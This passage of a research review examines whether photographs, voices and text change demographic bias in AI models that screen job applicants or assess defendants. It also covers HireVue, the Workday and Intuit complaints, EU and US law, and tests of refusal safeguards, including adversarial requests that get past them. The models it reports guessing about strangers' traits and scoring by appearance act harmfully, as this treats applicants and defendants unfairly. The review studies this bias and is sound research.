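GPT-4o-mini's pay gap came from the phrases. A man's name, title and pronouns alone did not raise its estimate. In the other models, both the phrases and these gender markers mattered, at least in the recruiter role. Part of the phrases' effect could be a reasonable response to the text, because some of them also describe the job, and a technical lead may well earn more than a people manager. This matters for comparisons with photographs, because a picture of a man doesn't add that information about the job.

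The wording of the job advertisement can also change the result. Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested six small open models and found that advertisements with words such as "competitive" lowered the scores of female candidates, while cooperative wording partly reversed the effect. Wording about "cultural fit" lowered the scores of candidates who were not White. The profiles stated each candidate's gender or race outright, and removing these labels showed that they were the main cause of the differences.

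Adding a name to a CV can change its score. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named CVs with nameless ones on eight AI platforms. One Gemini model scored an underqualified applicant lower with a name than without, whether the name was Black, Hispanic or White. One Claude model scored two stronger CVs higher with a name, again for all three groups. Comparing only Black and White names would miss these shifts.

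### Conditions for a fair comparison

Because text-only results vary so much, comparing a text-only result from one study with a photograph result from another cannot isolate the photograph's effect. A valid comparison requires the same model to make the same decision from the same facts, with the applicant's race or gender equally clear in the text and the photograph.

Published comparisons often fail to meet one of these conditions. Hirota and colleagues report a gender bias score of 21.43 for stories based on a sentence such as "I'm a woman" and 27.32 for stories based on a photograph. But the scores come from different models, Qwen2.5-7B and its vision-language counterpart, so the difference could be due to the photograph or to the vision-language model's extra training.

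It is difficult to make a racial cue equally clear in text and in photographs. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group that each CV was meant to signal. The models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but the White versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered "cannot tell". A portrait would usually make a White applicant's race clear. If the racial gap changed when portraits were added, the cause might be that the model could now tell who was White.

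Stating race in words, as in "The applicant is Black", is clear, but few real CVs contain such a sentence, and a model may treat it as a sign that someone is testing for bias.

Attaching an image can also change the answer regardless of what it shows, as the placeholder pictures in the reoffending experiment did. A blank image helps to separate this effect. If $B$ is the bias score under each condition, then

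$$B_{\text{picture}}-B_{\text{text}}=(B_{\text{blank}}-B_{\text{text}})+(B_{\text{picture}}-B_{\text{blank}}).$$

The first bracket is the effect of attaching an image with no content, and the second is the effect of the content. Separating the two effects this way only works if the text reveals the person's race or gender in all three conditions. Otherwise the model has no information about race or gender when the image is blank.

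### Choosing between two students

*Edu-MMBias*, the benchmark in which a model recommends one of two equally qualified students, includes the most striking result in favour of the claim that pictures make bias worse. Its researchers ran GPT-4o with pictures of the students and with text descriptions. They scored a choice as 1 if it favoured one group, 0 if it favoured the other and 0.5 if the model refused, then measured how far the average was from 0.5:

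| Trait that differed | Text | Pictures | Did the picture result differ significantly from zero bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.009 | 0.187 | yes |
| Social and economic status | 0.063 | 0.154 | yes |
| Health | 0.045 | 0.128 | yes |
| Gender | 0.018 | 0.060 | no |
| Hobbies | 0.010 | 0.035 | no |

If GPT-4o had never refused to choose, a value of 0.187 would mean that it chose one racial group over the other about 69% of the time. The researchers call visual input a "backdoor" through which stereotypes get past safeguards built for text.

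Refusals make this comparison much harder to interpret, and the paper doesn't give refusal rates for the two conditions. If GPT-4o had refused 98.2% of the text requests and chosen the same racial group in all the others, the score would be 0.509, which is 0.009 from neutral, exactly the published figure. So the text result could mean that the model treated the groups equally or that it hardly ever chose one.

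The two prompts may also have differed. The paper prints only the picture prompt, which includes a sample answer based on appearance. The text-only prompt could hardly have included the same answer, so the sample answer may account for some of the increase. The pictures in each pair also show different synthetic students rather than one student with an edited face, so the students may differ in attractiveness or expression.

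The score also doesn't show which group the bias favoured. In the benchmark's wider results, most models favoured students from poorer backgrounds, so a higher score for social status does not necessarily mean that pictures disadvantaged poorer students. The rise from 0.009 to 0.187 is good evidence that GPT-4o behaved differently with pictures, but much weaker evidence of how much unfairness they added.

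### Fewer "unknown" answers

In *Melange*, Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026) made a much larger comparison of how often models decline to choose. They adapted BBQ, a text benchmark of short scenes that leave out the information needed to answer, so the correct answer is always "unknown". In one scene, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the question is who the secretary was.

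For the picture version, the researchers placed two synthetic people in a matching scene and asked the same question, with "left", "right" and "unknown" as the options. The two people had the same apparent age, gender and race, except for the trait being tested. A third version added a neutral description of the scene. Each of the 12,640 scenarios had ten pictures, and 23 open models answered all three versions.

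| Model | "Unknown" with text | "Unknown" with a picture | "Unknown" with a picture and neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 95% | 85% | 83% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 92% | 80% | 74% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 96% | 54% | 56% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 91% | 38% | 53% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 48% | 7% | 6% |
| Average of 23 models | 79% | 50% | 55% |

All 23 models chose "unknown" less often with a photograph than with text alone. The drop averaged 29 percentage points and ranged from 10 to 53. Larger models did better in the Qwen2.5-VL family, but InternVL3.5-38B had the biggest drop. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had the best text score and still fell by 41 points, so a good score on a text benchmark does not reliably predict how a model will respond to photographs.

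The drop does not measure how biased the answers were. When models did choose a person, the choice matched the stereotype 85% of the time with text but only 73% with pictures. Combining these averages gives a rough picture of 100 questions:

| | "Unknown" | Stereotyped answer | Opposite answer | Stereotyped minus opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 79 | 18 | 3 | 15 |
| Picture | 50 | 36 | 14 | 22 |

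Stereotyped answers about doubled, but answers against the stereotype rose more than fourfold. The surplus of stereotyped answers over answers against the stereotype grew from about 15 to 22 per 100, far less than the drop of 29 in "unknown" answers would suggest. The surplus is only an estimate because the stereotype figures do not cover every question or trait. Much of the change came from models guessing more, often in both directions.

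Rezaei and colleagues checked whether the models had misread the pictures by asking seven of them which person had the trait in question, such as which one looked wealthier. The models were right 90% to 95% of the time. LLaVA-OneVision-7B was right 93% of the time, about the same as models that chose "unknown" ten times as often, so misreading the pictures does not explain the results.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The text version states the two people's traits and includes a short story, while the picture version without added text has neither. The researchers also did not control clothing colour or facial expression. The questions, like those in many face benchmarks, prompt the model to guess about strangers without a CV or case file.

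### Text, a blank image and a full picture

*From Individuals to Interactions* (Xu and Wang, 2025) used the blank-image control. Six models wrote character profiles and a short story about a man and a woman in a given relationship, such as hackathon teammates or a career consultant and a client. The prompt gave both characters common American first names, so their gender was clear without the picture. The models received the text alone, the text with a blank image, or the text with a synthetic picture of two people.

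The researchers scored the output on eight measures, two of which appear in the table. "Warmth" is the difference in how much of each character's description concerned warmth rather than competence. "Status" is based on which character a separate language model judged to have the higher status, excluding stories without a clear difference. Positive numbers mean men scored higher, and negative numbers mean women did.

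| Model | Warmth: text | Warmth: blank | Warmth: picture | Status: text | Status: blank | Status: picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | −8.0 | −5.5 | −6.6 | +0.6 | +8.6 | +3.0 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | −10.3 | −3.9 | −7.3 | −3.9 | +1.5 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −4.8 | −5.1 | −8.3 | +3.8 | +2.0 | +0.9 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | −2.1 | −0.6 | −7.9 | −10.0 | +19.5 | −1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +2.7 | +1.5 | +2.9 | −5.9 | +2.7 | −3.9 |
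| GPT-4o | −3.0 | −0.6 | −3.9 | −8.4 | +1.1 | −13.1 |

Testing six models on eight measures gave 48 comparisons between text-only input and photographs. The direction of the bias was the same in 44 of them. The size of the bias was larger with photographs in 26 comparisons and with text alone in 22.

Pictures affected the models differently. They increased the gap on seven of the eight measures for GPT-4o and reduced it on seven for Phi-4-Multimodal. Many of these changes are tiny and the researchers give no margins of error for them, so the counts are only a rough guide. *Edu-MMBias* compared text with pictures only in GPT-4o, and its result might have been different with another model.

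The blank image had a surprisingly large effect on status. It made all six models favour men, including four that favoured women with text alone. For GPT-4o, adding a blank image to the text changed the status score by +9.6 points, and replacing the blank image with a real picture changed it by −14.2. These shifts partly offset each other, so the score with a real picture was only 4.7 points lower than with text alone. A study without the blank image would have found this smaller difference and missed the two larger shifts.

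The Janus result of +19.5 may be unreliable. With a blank image, the model scored exactly zero on three other measures, which suggests that its stories were often unusable. The scores also depend on the judge. With a second language model as judge, GPT-4o's status score with pictures was −25.3 instead of −13.1, a larger change than the one between text and pictures. The direction for Qwen2.5-VL-3B also reversed.

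### Why a picture might change the answer

One explanation is that developers train models to be careful with words such as "Black" or "elderly", and a photograph conveys the same information without those words. The *Melange* results fit this explanation well. Models that declined to guess when the text stated a trait often guessed when a photograph showed it, even though they recognised the trait in the photograph.

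But BBQ has been public since 2022, so some models may have learned to answer its specific questions. They would then lose that advantage in any new format, including reworded text. The blank-image results are also hard to explain by a filter failing to catch stereotypes, because the wording was the same and the image showed no one.

Gao and colleagues suggest that later training pushed text-only models towards favouring Black applicants. If that training doesn't affect how models respond to photographs, adding a photograph should move a model back towards favouring White applicants. However, the portraits that Yu and colleagues added to CVs mostly moved scores in the opposite direction.

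A second possibility is that training on images and text together teaches a model new associations. This could explain differences between a vision-language model and a related text-only model, as in the comparisons by Hirota and colleagues and by Howard and colleagues. It explains less about the other three studies, which used the same trained model in every condition. In those studies, joint training could matter only if it taught the model associations that pictures activate and words do not.

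Attempts to locate such associations have had different results for different models. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) found more bias in CLIP's image encoder than in its text encoder, and the reverse in Google's PaliGemma2. The GLIP result described earlier, where images mattered more, may therefore not be typical.

The third explanation is that a picture contains more information than a label, including clothes, age, attractiveness and setting, all of which changed models' answers in earlier experiments. In *Edu-MMBias*, the sample instructions for drawing a low-income student asked for "simple but neat clothes". A model that reacts to those clothes might react the same way to a written description of them, so its reaction does not necessarily show that the picture bypassed a safeguard.

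Researchers could test this by replacing each picture with a detailed written description. If the bias stayed the same, the extra information in the picture would be the likely cause, whereas if it fell, the visual form itself would matter. None of these studies included such a condition, so the explanations are difficult to separate, and all of them may be partly true.

All 23 open models that Rezaei and colleagues tested guessed about strangers more readily from a picture than from a sentence. When the model also has a CV, whether a photograph widens the gap between groups seems to depend on the model, the job and the trait, so the evidence does not support a general claim that pictures make bias worse.

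### Voices compared with faces

Some newer models accept sound as well as images, which matters for recorded interviews. In *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, Elobaid (2026) tested four of these models on recognition tasks, such as identifying a person's age, gender or language. Accuracy generally differed more between groups with audio than with images or video.

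Phi-4-Multimodal labelled almost every voice in one collection as female, so it correctly labelled 95% of the women and under 2% of the men. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised gender almost perfectly from the same recordings, but its accuracy on age was 95% for speakers under 30 and 10% to 26% for the older groups. When it judged age from faces in the same collection, its accuracy ranged from 40% to 88%.

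Image input also produced serious errors. Qwen2.5-Omni assigned nearly everyone in that collection the same middle skin tone, so it was right for people near the middle of the scale and wrong for everyone with the lightest or darkest skin.

None of these results measure bias in a decision. A model that can't tell a man's voice from a woman's may even be less able to discriminate by gender. The more obvious danger for job applicants is an inaccurate transcript. When people read a text aloud, Phi-4-Multimodal transcribed about 66% of the words correctly in English and almost none in Hindi, while Gemini transcribed 85% and 78%. Elobaid compared languages, not accents within one language, so the results don't show how well either model would transcribe a native Hindi speaker's interview in English.

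## Deployed systems, legal complaints and legal limits

Most hiring software in documented use processes text. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, cites surveys in which more than 80% of American employers used AI tools in hiring, but that figure covers tools of every kind. Systems that analyse people's faces have also drawn complaints, mostly about technology older than vision-language models.

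| System | Input | Type | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| HireVue's facial component, dropped in 2020 | Facial movements in recorded interviews | Older face analysis | Part of an applicant's score |
| HireVue's scored interviews, 2026 | Transcripts of answers | Speech recognition and a text-only language model | Applicant's score |
| Workday's matching features | CVs and job postings | Text matching | Comparing applicants with a vacancy |
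| Maki's anti-cheating check | Images of the applicant during an interview | Vision-language model | Checking that the applicant is alone |
| Police face recognition | Photographs and video stills | Older face analysis | Suggesting who a person is |
| COMPAS | Criminal record and questionnaire | Statistical score | Predicting reoffending |

### HireVue's facial analysis

HireVue, an American company, sells software that records job applicants answering set questions on camera and scores them. The software used to score their faces as well as their words. According to *In re HireVue*, from the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the company attributed 10% to 30% of a score to facial expressions and the rest to language. If two applicants gave identical answers but their facial scores differed by 20 points out of 100, their totals would differ by 2 to 6 points.

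EPIC complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that HireVue's tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias. About a year later, in January 2021, HireVue announced that it would stop using facial analysis (EPIC, 2021).

SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, reported in *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* that the company had dropped facial analysis in March 2020. HireVue explained that language analysis had improved so much that analyzing faces added little, though its chief data scientist said that facial movements such as smiling did correlate with performance in some customer-facing jobs. The chief executive added that the feature was no longer worth the public concern it caused.

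None of this established whether the facial component scored demographic groups differently. HireVue released an outside audit with its announcement, and the auditors concluded that the assessments worked as advertised on fairness. But they examined only one representative case, a set of ready-made assessments for early-career applicants, and said the audit was not comprehensive. There is good evidence that a company scored real applicants' faces, but no published measurement of any resulting bias.

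HireVue now scores interviews using only a transcript, according to its 2026 guide for employers. Speech recognition produces the transcript. A version of RoBERTa, an open language model from Meta, processes it, and a regression model converts the result into scores for skills such as problem solving. Across 99,411 answers, these scores had a correlation of 0.69 with those of expert human raters, so they account for just under half of the variation in the human scores.

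### Products built on vision-language models

A separate HireVue feature uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to summarise interviews. Claude can accept images, but HireVue says the summaries are based on transcripts. Knowing which model a product uses is therefore not enough to tell whether an applicant's appearance can affect the result.

Maki, which sells automated interviews, has the clearest example of a hiring product that gives images to a vision-language model. According to Google Cloud, Maki uses Gemini Vision to check that applicants are alone, as a precaution against cheating. Other models conduct the interview and score the answers. A false alarm could still prevent someone, such as an applicant who shares a room, from getting a job. If false alarms were more common for some groups, that would also be demographic bias.

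Companies already sell facial analysis by vision-language models for other purposes. According to Google Cloud, Conveo uses Gemini to analyze facial expressions and tone of voice along with the transcripts of its market-research interviews. An employer could do the same with a recorded job interview.

SAP's *Streamline hiring with AI-driven video screening*, an undated vendor listing, offers "bias-free assessments" and includes facial expressions and tone in its "objective data". It is unclear whether the product uses a vision-language model. But expressions vary with culture, context and disability, as Merve Hickok, an AI ethics lecturer, pointed out when SHRM interviewed her about HireVue.

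Research prototypes combine more of these functions. *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (2025) describes an assistant in which a language model directs CV analysis, checks of public profiles and basic video analysis. The researchers tested it on 64 real candidates for a software engineering job and compared its recommendations with those of an experienced recruiter. This comparison would not reveal a bias that the system and the recruiter shared, and 64 people are too few for a useful comparison between demographic groups.

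No lawsuit or official finding appears to concern a vision-language model that scored an applicant's face. This is only weak evidence that such harm is rare. Experts told Reuters that lawsuits over hiring AI are few partly because many applicants do not know when employers use it. A recruiter who uploads a CV with a portrait to a general-purpose chatbot may leave no record that an applicant could find.

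### A failed promotion at Intuit

The most detailed complaint about promotion also involves HireVue, though it concerns speech and captions rather than faces. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed it with state and federal agencies on 19 March 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Intuit, HireVue Accused of AI Job Bias Against Deaf Woman* (2025). The ACLU represented D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who worked seasonally for Intuit, which makes TurboTax.

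According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), D.K. had spent three tax seasons as a lead on a team of about 400 tax associates and earned a bonus each year. After the 2023 season, her manager encouraged her to apply for promotion to seasonal manager, and she applied in spring 2024. Intuit asked her to complete a video interview on HireVue's platform. She requested a human captioner, and Intuit replied that the software had subtitles. She could not find a way to turn them on, so she relied on less accurate captions from her browser.

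Intuit rejected her in August. An email the following month advised her to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening".

The ACLU alleges that the interview was inaccessible and that software probably scored D.K. unfairly, because speech recognition would have garbled her answers and a language model would then have scored the garbled text. The complaint cites a study in which several speech recognition systems got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers.

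HireVue reports an average word error rate below 10% in English for the transcription software it uses now. The average could be that low even if the rate were much higher for some speakers. For example, if the error rate were 8% for 99% of speakers and 50% for the remaining 1%, the average would be 8.4%. HireVue also states that its scoring ignores accents because it uses only text, but transcription errors caused by an accent change the text being scored.

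D.K. had already run into this problem at Intuit, according to the complaint. Software that checked whether staff followed a script gave her low marks because it did not recognise all her words. Intuit then moved her from telephone calls to written chat.

D.K. and HireVue disagree about whether AI scored the interview. D.K. inferred that it did from the email's return address and generic wording, while HireVue's chief executive said publicly that Intuit had not used an AI assessment for this interview. The claim about missing captions does not depend on whether AI was used. The claim about race is weaker because it relies on general research into speech recognition, without pass rates for Indigenous or other applicants at Intuit. Neither agency appears to have published a finding.

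In October 2026 the ACLU (2026) filed another complaint about a hiring test, Criteria Corporation's Emotify. Applicants have to match faces with emotions, but no model analyses their own faces. The ACLU argues that the matching task may screen out autistic people.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that employers using its recruiting software rejected him more than 100 times. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), some rejections came within hours, and his CV listed Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which could have signalled his race. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its tools on information about employers' existing staff, which reproduces old biases. Workday denies this and argues that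 its tools consider only qualifications and that its customers make the decisions.

Judge Rita Lin has so far ruled on who can sue whom and under which laws, but not on whether Workday's software discriminates. She rejected the claim that Workday discriminated intentionally but let disparate-impact claims proceed. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she declined to treat Workday as an employment agency but accepted that it could be an "agent" of employers that had given it the task of rejecting or advancing candidates. Other vendors could face the same argument, including any that offer a vision-language model for screening.

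In May 2025 the judge in *Mobley v. Workday* allowed people aged 40 and over to join a nationwide collective action against Workday. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard for this preliminary step a low bar. In March 2026 she held that federal age discrimination law covers job applicants, as HR Dive reported. In July she refused Workday an early appeal on age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

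Judge Lin's ruling of 22 June 2026 extended the case to California law. Applicants outside California can rely on that law too, because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from its headquarters in the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, add that Workday's liability under California law does not depend on whether the employer is liable. Judge Lin also let one plaintiff argue that the software can infer illness from signs such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiff had not asked permission to add it, without ruling on whether it was true.

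The plaintiffs asked in September for permission to sue as a class over race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that for most of these people there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

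Workday argues that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. Nobody can therefore tell from a rejection alone whether AI was involved, but the features could still have made a difference. If they raised older applicants' rejection rate from 92% to 96%, for example, most of those applicants would still report rejections from both sets of employers. Testing for an effect requires comparing rejection rates by age with and without the feature, and Workday points out that the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages.

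Mobley's own 100 rejections are similarly hard to interpret without the success rate of comparable applicants. The plaintiffs cite more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers through Workday in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance of success, only about 4 in 10,000 people would be rejected 100 times in a row. If the chance were 1%, about 37% would be.

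Nothing in the dispute turns on photographs. The named features compare CVs or applications with job postings, or bring up past applicants for recruiters.

*AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* as a test of whether an AI score for a job applicant triggers duties under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on credit and background checks. If it does, applicants could gain a right to see and correct the information behind their scores without first proving discrimination.

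Access would help, because applicants can learn little by testing these systems themselves. In July 2026 Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reported tests of two recruitment platforms in which the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. The campaign group did not test for demographic bias. If an applicant resubmits a CV under another name and gets a higher score, the same instability could be the cause, rather than the name.

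### Police and courts

Police use face recognition to identify people, which requires no judgement of character. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after software matched his driving-licence photograph to footage of a shop theft he had nothing to do with. After the match, a detective showed a set of photographs to a security contractor who had watched only the footage, and she picked Williams. The city paid him $300,000 in a 2024 settlement. By January 2025 the *Washington Post* had counted at least eight such wrongful arrests in the United States, mostly of Black people. These cases document serious harm, but they cannot be used to calculate an error rate without the number of searches for each group.

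COMPAS predicts reoffending from a defendant's record and answers to a questionnaire. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed its scores for more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups. Researchers later proved that when the groups' reoffending rates differ, an imperfect score generally cannot meet Northpointe's standard and also have equal error rates for both groups. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing, provided they received warnings about the scores' limits.

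No court appears to have publicly acknowledged using a vision-language model to decide bail or set a sentence. As with recruiters, though, a judge or clerk could consult a chatbot without recording it. Police forces use generative AI for paperwork. Axon's Draft One, for example, drafts reports from the audio of body-camera recordings rather than the video, so it is a text application. Companies also sell software that searches camera footage using a written description, a task suited to models like CLIP, but they often don't disclose which model they use.

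### The EU AI Act

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions at work from biometric data such as the face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to job applicants as well as employees. The ban would cover software that rated an applicant's enthusiasm from facial expressions, but not software that scored only a transcript, because text is not biometric data.

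The emotion ban would also not cover much of the behaviour in the experiments above. A model that rates someone as a strong candidate from a portrait has made an unwarranted inference, but not necessarily about an emotion. Article 5 separately bans the use of biometric data to sort individuals by inferred race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. That ban could cover a request to guess an applicant's religion from a photograph, but is much less likely to cover a suitability score that merely shifts with the applicant's race.

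In criminal justice, the same article bans predicting whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Asking a model to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending from a mugshot alone would almost certainly break this rule. The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. A model that received a full case file along with the mugshot might qualify for this exemption, even if the face influenced its answer.

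The Act classes many uses it does not ban as high-risk. Annex III lists systems for recruiting and selecting people, for decisions on promotion or dismissal, and for evaluating performance. It also lists certain police systems that assess the risk of reoffending, and systems that help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their training data for bias, keep logs and design the systems so that people can oversee them.

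These duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The bans and the EU's discrimination and data protection laws remain in force.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations, including technical documentation. An employer that built a CV screener on a chatbot could therefore become its legal provider. It is less clear whether the same applies to a manager who uploads two staff files to a chatbot and asks whom to promote.

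### Federal policy in the United States

The US government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact liability, but private plaintiffs still rely on it. The EEOC supported Mobley's case in 2024. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement the lowest priority, and the EEOC told its staff to close pending charges based only on that theory by the end of September. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion declaring the EEOC's reading of the doctrine unconstitutional.

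That opinion does not bind the courts, and Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination statute in 1991. Judge Lin's June and July 2026 rulings allowed such claims to continue in the Workday case. In practice, applicants now have to find their own lawyers and evidence, which is especially hard with AI screening because the employer and vendor hold the scores.

People in the criminal justice system have fewer legal options. In December 2025 the Justice Department withdrew its disparate-impact regulations for organisations that receive federal money, which include many police departments and state courts. Private plaintiffs had been unable to enforce those regulations since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, so the withdrawal removed the main means of enforcing them. Defendants can still bring constitutional claims, but these generally require proof of intentional discrimination.

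### City and state rules

| Place | Rule | Start | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | Annual bias audit and notice to candidates |
| Illinois | AI Video Interview Act | January 2020 | Notice, explanation and consent before AI analyses a video interview |
| Illinois | Human Rights Act amendment | January 2026 | No AI with a discriminatory effect in employment decisions |
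| California | Civil Rights Council regulations | October 2025 | Discrimination law covers automated decisions; four years of records |
| California | Privacy agency regulations | January 2027 | Notice, access and, with exceptions, a right to opt out |
| Colorado | SB 26-189 | January 2027 | Notice, explanation of adverse decisions and human review |

New York's law covers promotion as well as hiring. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group $g$ that scores above the median for all candidates, then divides it by the share for the highest-scoring group:

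$$\text{impact ratio}_g=\frac{P(\text{score}>\text{median}\mid g)}{\max_h P(\text{score}>\text{median}\mid h)}.$$

This is the selection ratio calculated from the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the share selected, and it can miss bias among the highest scorers. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 500 from each of two groups, and half of each group scores above the median, so the ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 50 highest scorers, all 50 could still come from one group.

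The audit has to cover sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these. It does not have to cover age or disability, which are central to the Workday and Intuit cases. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law.

An employer can avoid the audit by giving the score less weight. The city's rules apply only if a tool's output is the sole criterion, counts for more than any other criterion, or is used to override human judgement. They would probably not apply to a recruiter who treats a chatbot's assessment of a CV and portrait as one consideration among several.

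*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day. Enforcement has been weak. In a December 2025 audit, the state comptroller's office found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city's enforcement agency had found only one.

Illinois has the law that most directly addresses AI analysis of recorded interviews. Employers must tell applicants how the AI works and what general characteristics it evaluates, and get their consent. An employer that relies only on AI analysis of a video to decide whom to interview in person must also report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. A newer amendment to the state's Human Rights Act covers AI used in hiring, promotion and dismissal, whatever type of input it analyzes, and prohibits using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group.

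California's civil rights regulations warn that a system which analyses an applicant's facial expressions, tone of voice or other physical characteristics may discriminate by race, national origin, gender or disability. They also make an employer's testing for bias relevant to a discrimination claim, including how good and how recent the tests were. An employer that uses portraits to screen applicants and has never compared results between groups would have a weak defence.

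Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and employers to complete impact assessments. Lawmakers postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with the narrower statute in the table, which drops the duty of care. The ACLU brought D.K.'s complaint under Colorado's general anti-discrimination law and two federal statutes, not under either version of the AI law. All three apply whether a manager, a text-only model or a vision-language model made the judgement.

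## Tests of safeguards

Developers can train a model to refuse questions about what a face reveals, or alter it so that faces affect its answers less. Employers and courts can leave out the photograph or have a person review the output. Researchers have tested all of these safeguards, though rarely on a hiring or sentencing decision that included a photograph.

### Refusing to judge a face

GPT-4V was the version of GPT-4 that accepted images. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the company trained it to refuse requests to identify people, name their sensitive traits, such as race or age, or make "ungrounded inferences" about them. OpenAI's examples of the last kind are "who is more dangerous?" and "what job does she have?"

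Early versions of the model answered such questions, often with stereotypes. OpenAI trained the final version on examples from outside testers who had provoked these answers, and in internal tests it refused all ungrounded inference requests. OpenAI called this approach conservative and hoped to relax it for low-risk questions, partly because blind people who used the model through the app Be My Eyes wanted descriptions of the faces around them.

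OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) extended the policy to voices, which matters for recorded interviews. The model was supposed to refuse questions about how intelligent a speaker sounded, but answer questions about their accent cautiously. Its share of correct responses rose from 60% to 84% during development. Both percentages cover the two kinds of question together, so some of the remaining errors may be needless refusals.

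In April 2025 OpenAI (2025) published results for three newer models, including tests with adversarial requests designed to get around the refusal:

| Model | Correct refusals, ordinary requests | Correct refusals, adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 95% | 82% |
| o3 | 99% | 92% |
| o4-mini | 95% | 81% |

These appear to be the latest figures OpenAI has published on ungrounded inference from images. The vision tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August system card, cover hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content. The vision section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, reports the same type of test, on disallowed requests that combine text and images. OpenAI may still train its models to refuse requests to judge faces, but neither vision section gives refusal rates for such requests.

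Even if a model refused every request to judge a face, such as "Does this applicant look honest?", it would have no reason to refuse "Score this CV from 0 to 100". A portrait can still change that score, as it did for GPT-4o in PopResume.

Hirota and colleagues got no refusals when they presented a face as the user's own photograph, but health workers appeared more often in stories for Black users and lawyers more often in stories for White users.

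OpenAI already runs a similar test with names. A user gives a typically male or female name and then asks for something unrelated, such as a fairy tale, and another model checks the answers for harmful stereotypes. Replacing the name with a photograph would test whether a person's appearance influences the answers, which refusal rates do not measure.

### Leaving out the photograph

Removing the photograph hides everything that only the picture shows, such as the applicant's weight, attractiveness, headscarf or office background. In several of the experiments above, such cues changed the answers more than race or gender did. Removing the photograph also ends any advantage that applicants get simply from attaching an image.

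Removing photos does less to prevent bias by race and gender, because names and other details in the text often reveal both, as PopResume and the text-only audits showed. Removing names as well would help, but other clues would remain. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite earlier research showing that descriptions of people's careers carry information about gender, and that hiring tools can disadvantage a group even when they aren't given protected traits.

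Names may matter most when a CV contains little else. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* reports that biased outcomes rose by 22.2% when researchers cut CVs to a name and a job title. Short CVs are common among people applying for their first job or returning to work after caring for relatives or serving a prison sentence.

Removing a mugshot from a case file has the same limitation, because the text can still include the defendant's name, pronouns and dialect, as well as the victim's race.

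Removing photographs may not help non-White applicants. The PopResume portraits mostly shifted scores slightly in their favour, so removing the portraits would shift the scores back. The gaps are therefore worth measuring both with and without photographs, but this effect is a poor reason to keep portraits, which are not evidence of ability.

### Retraining the bail models

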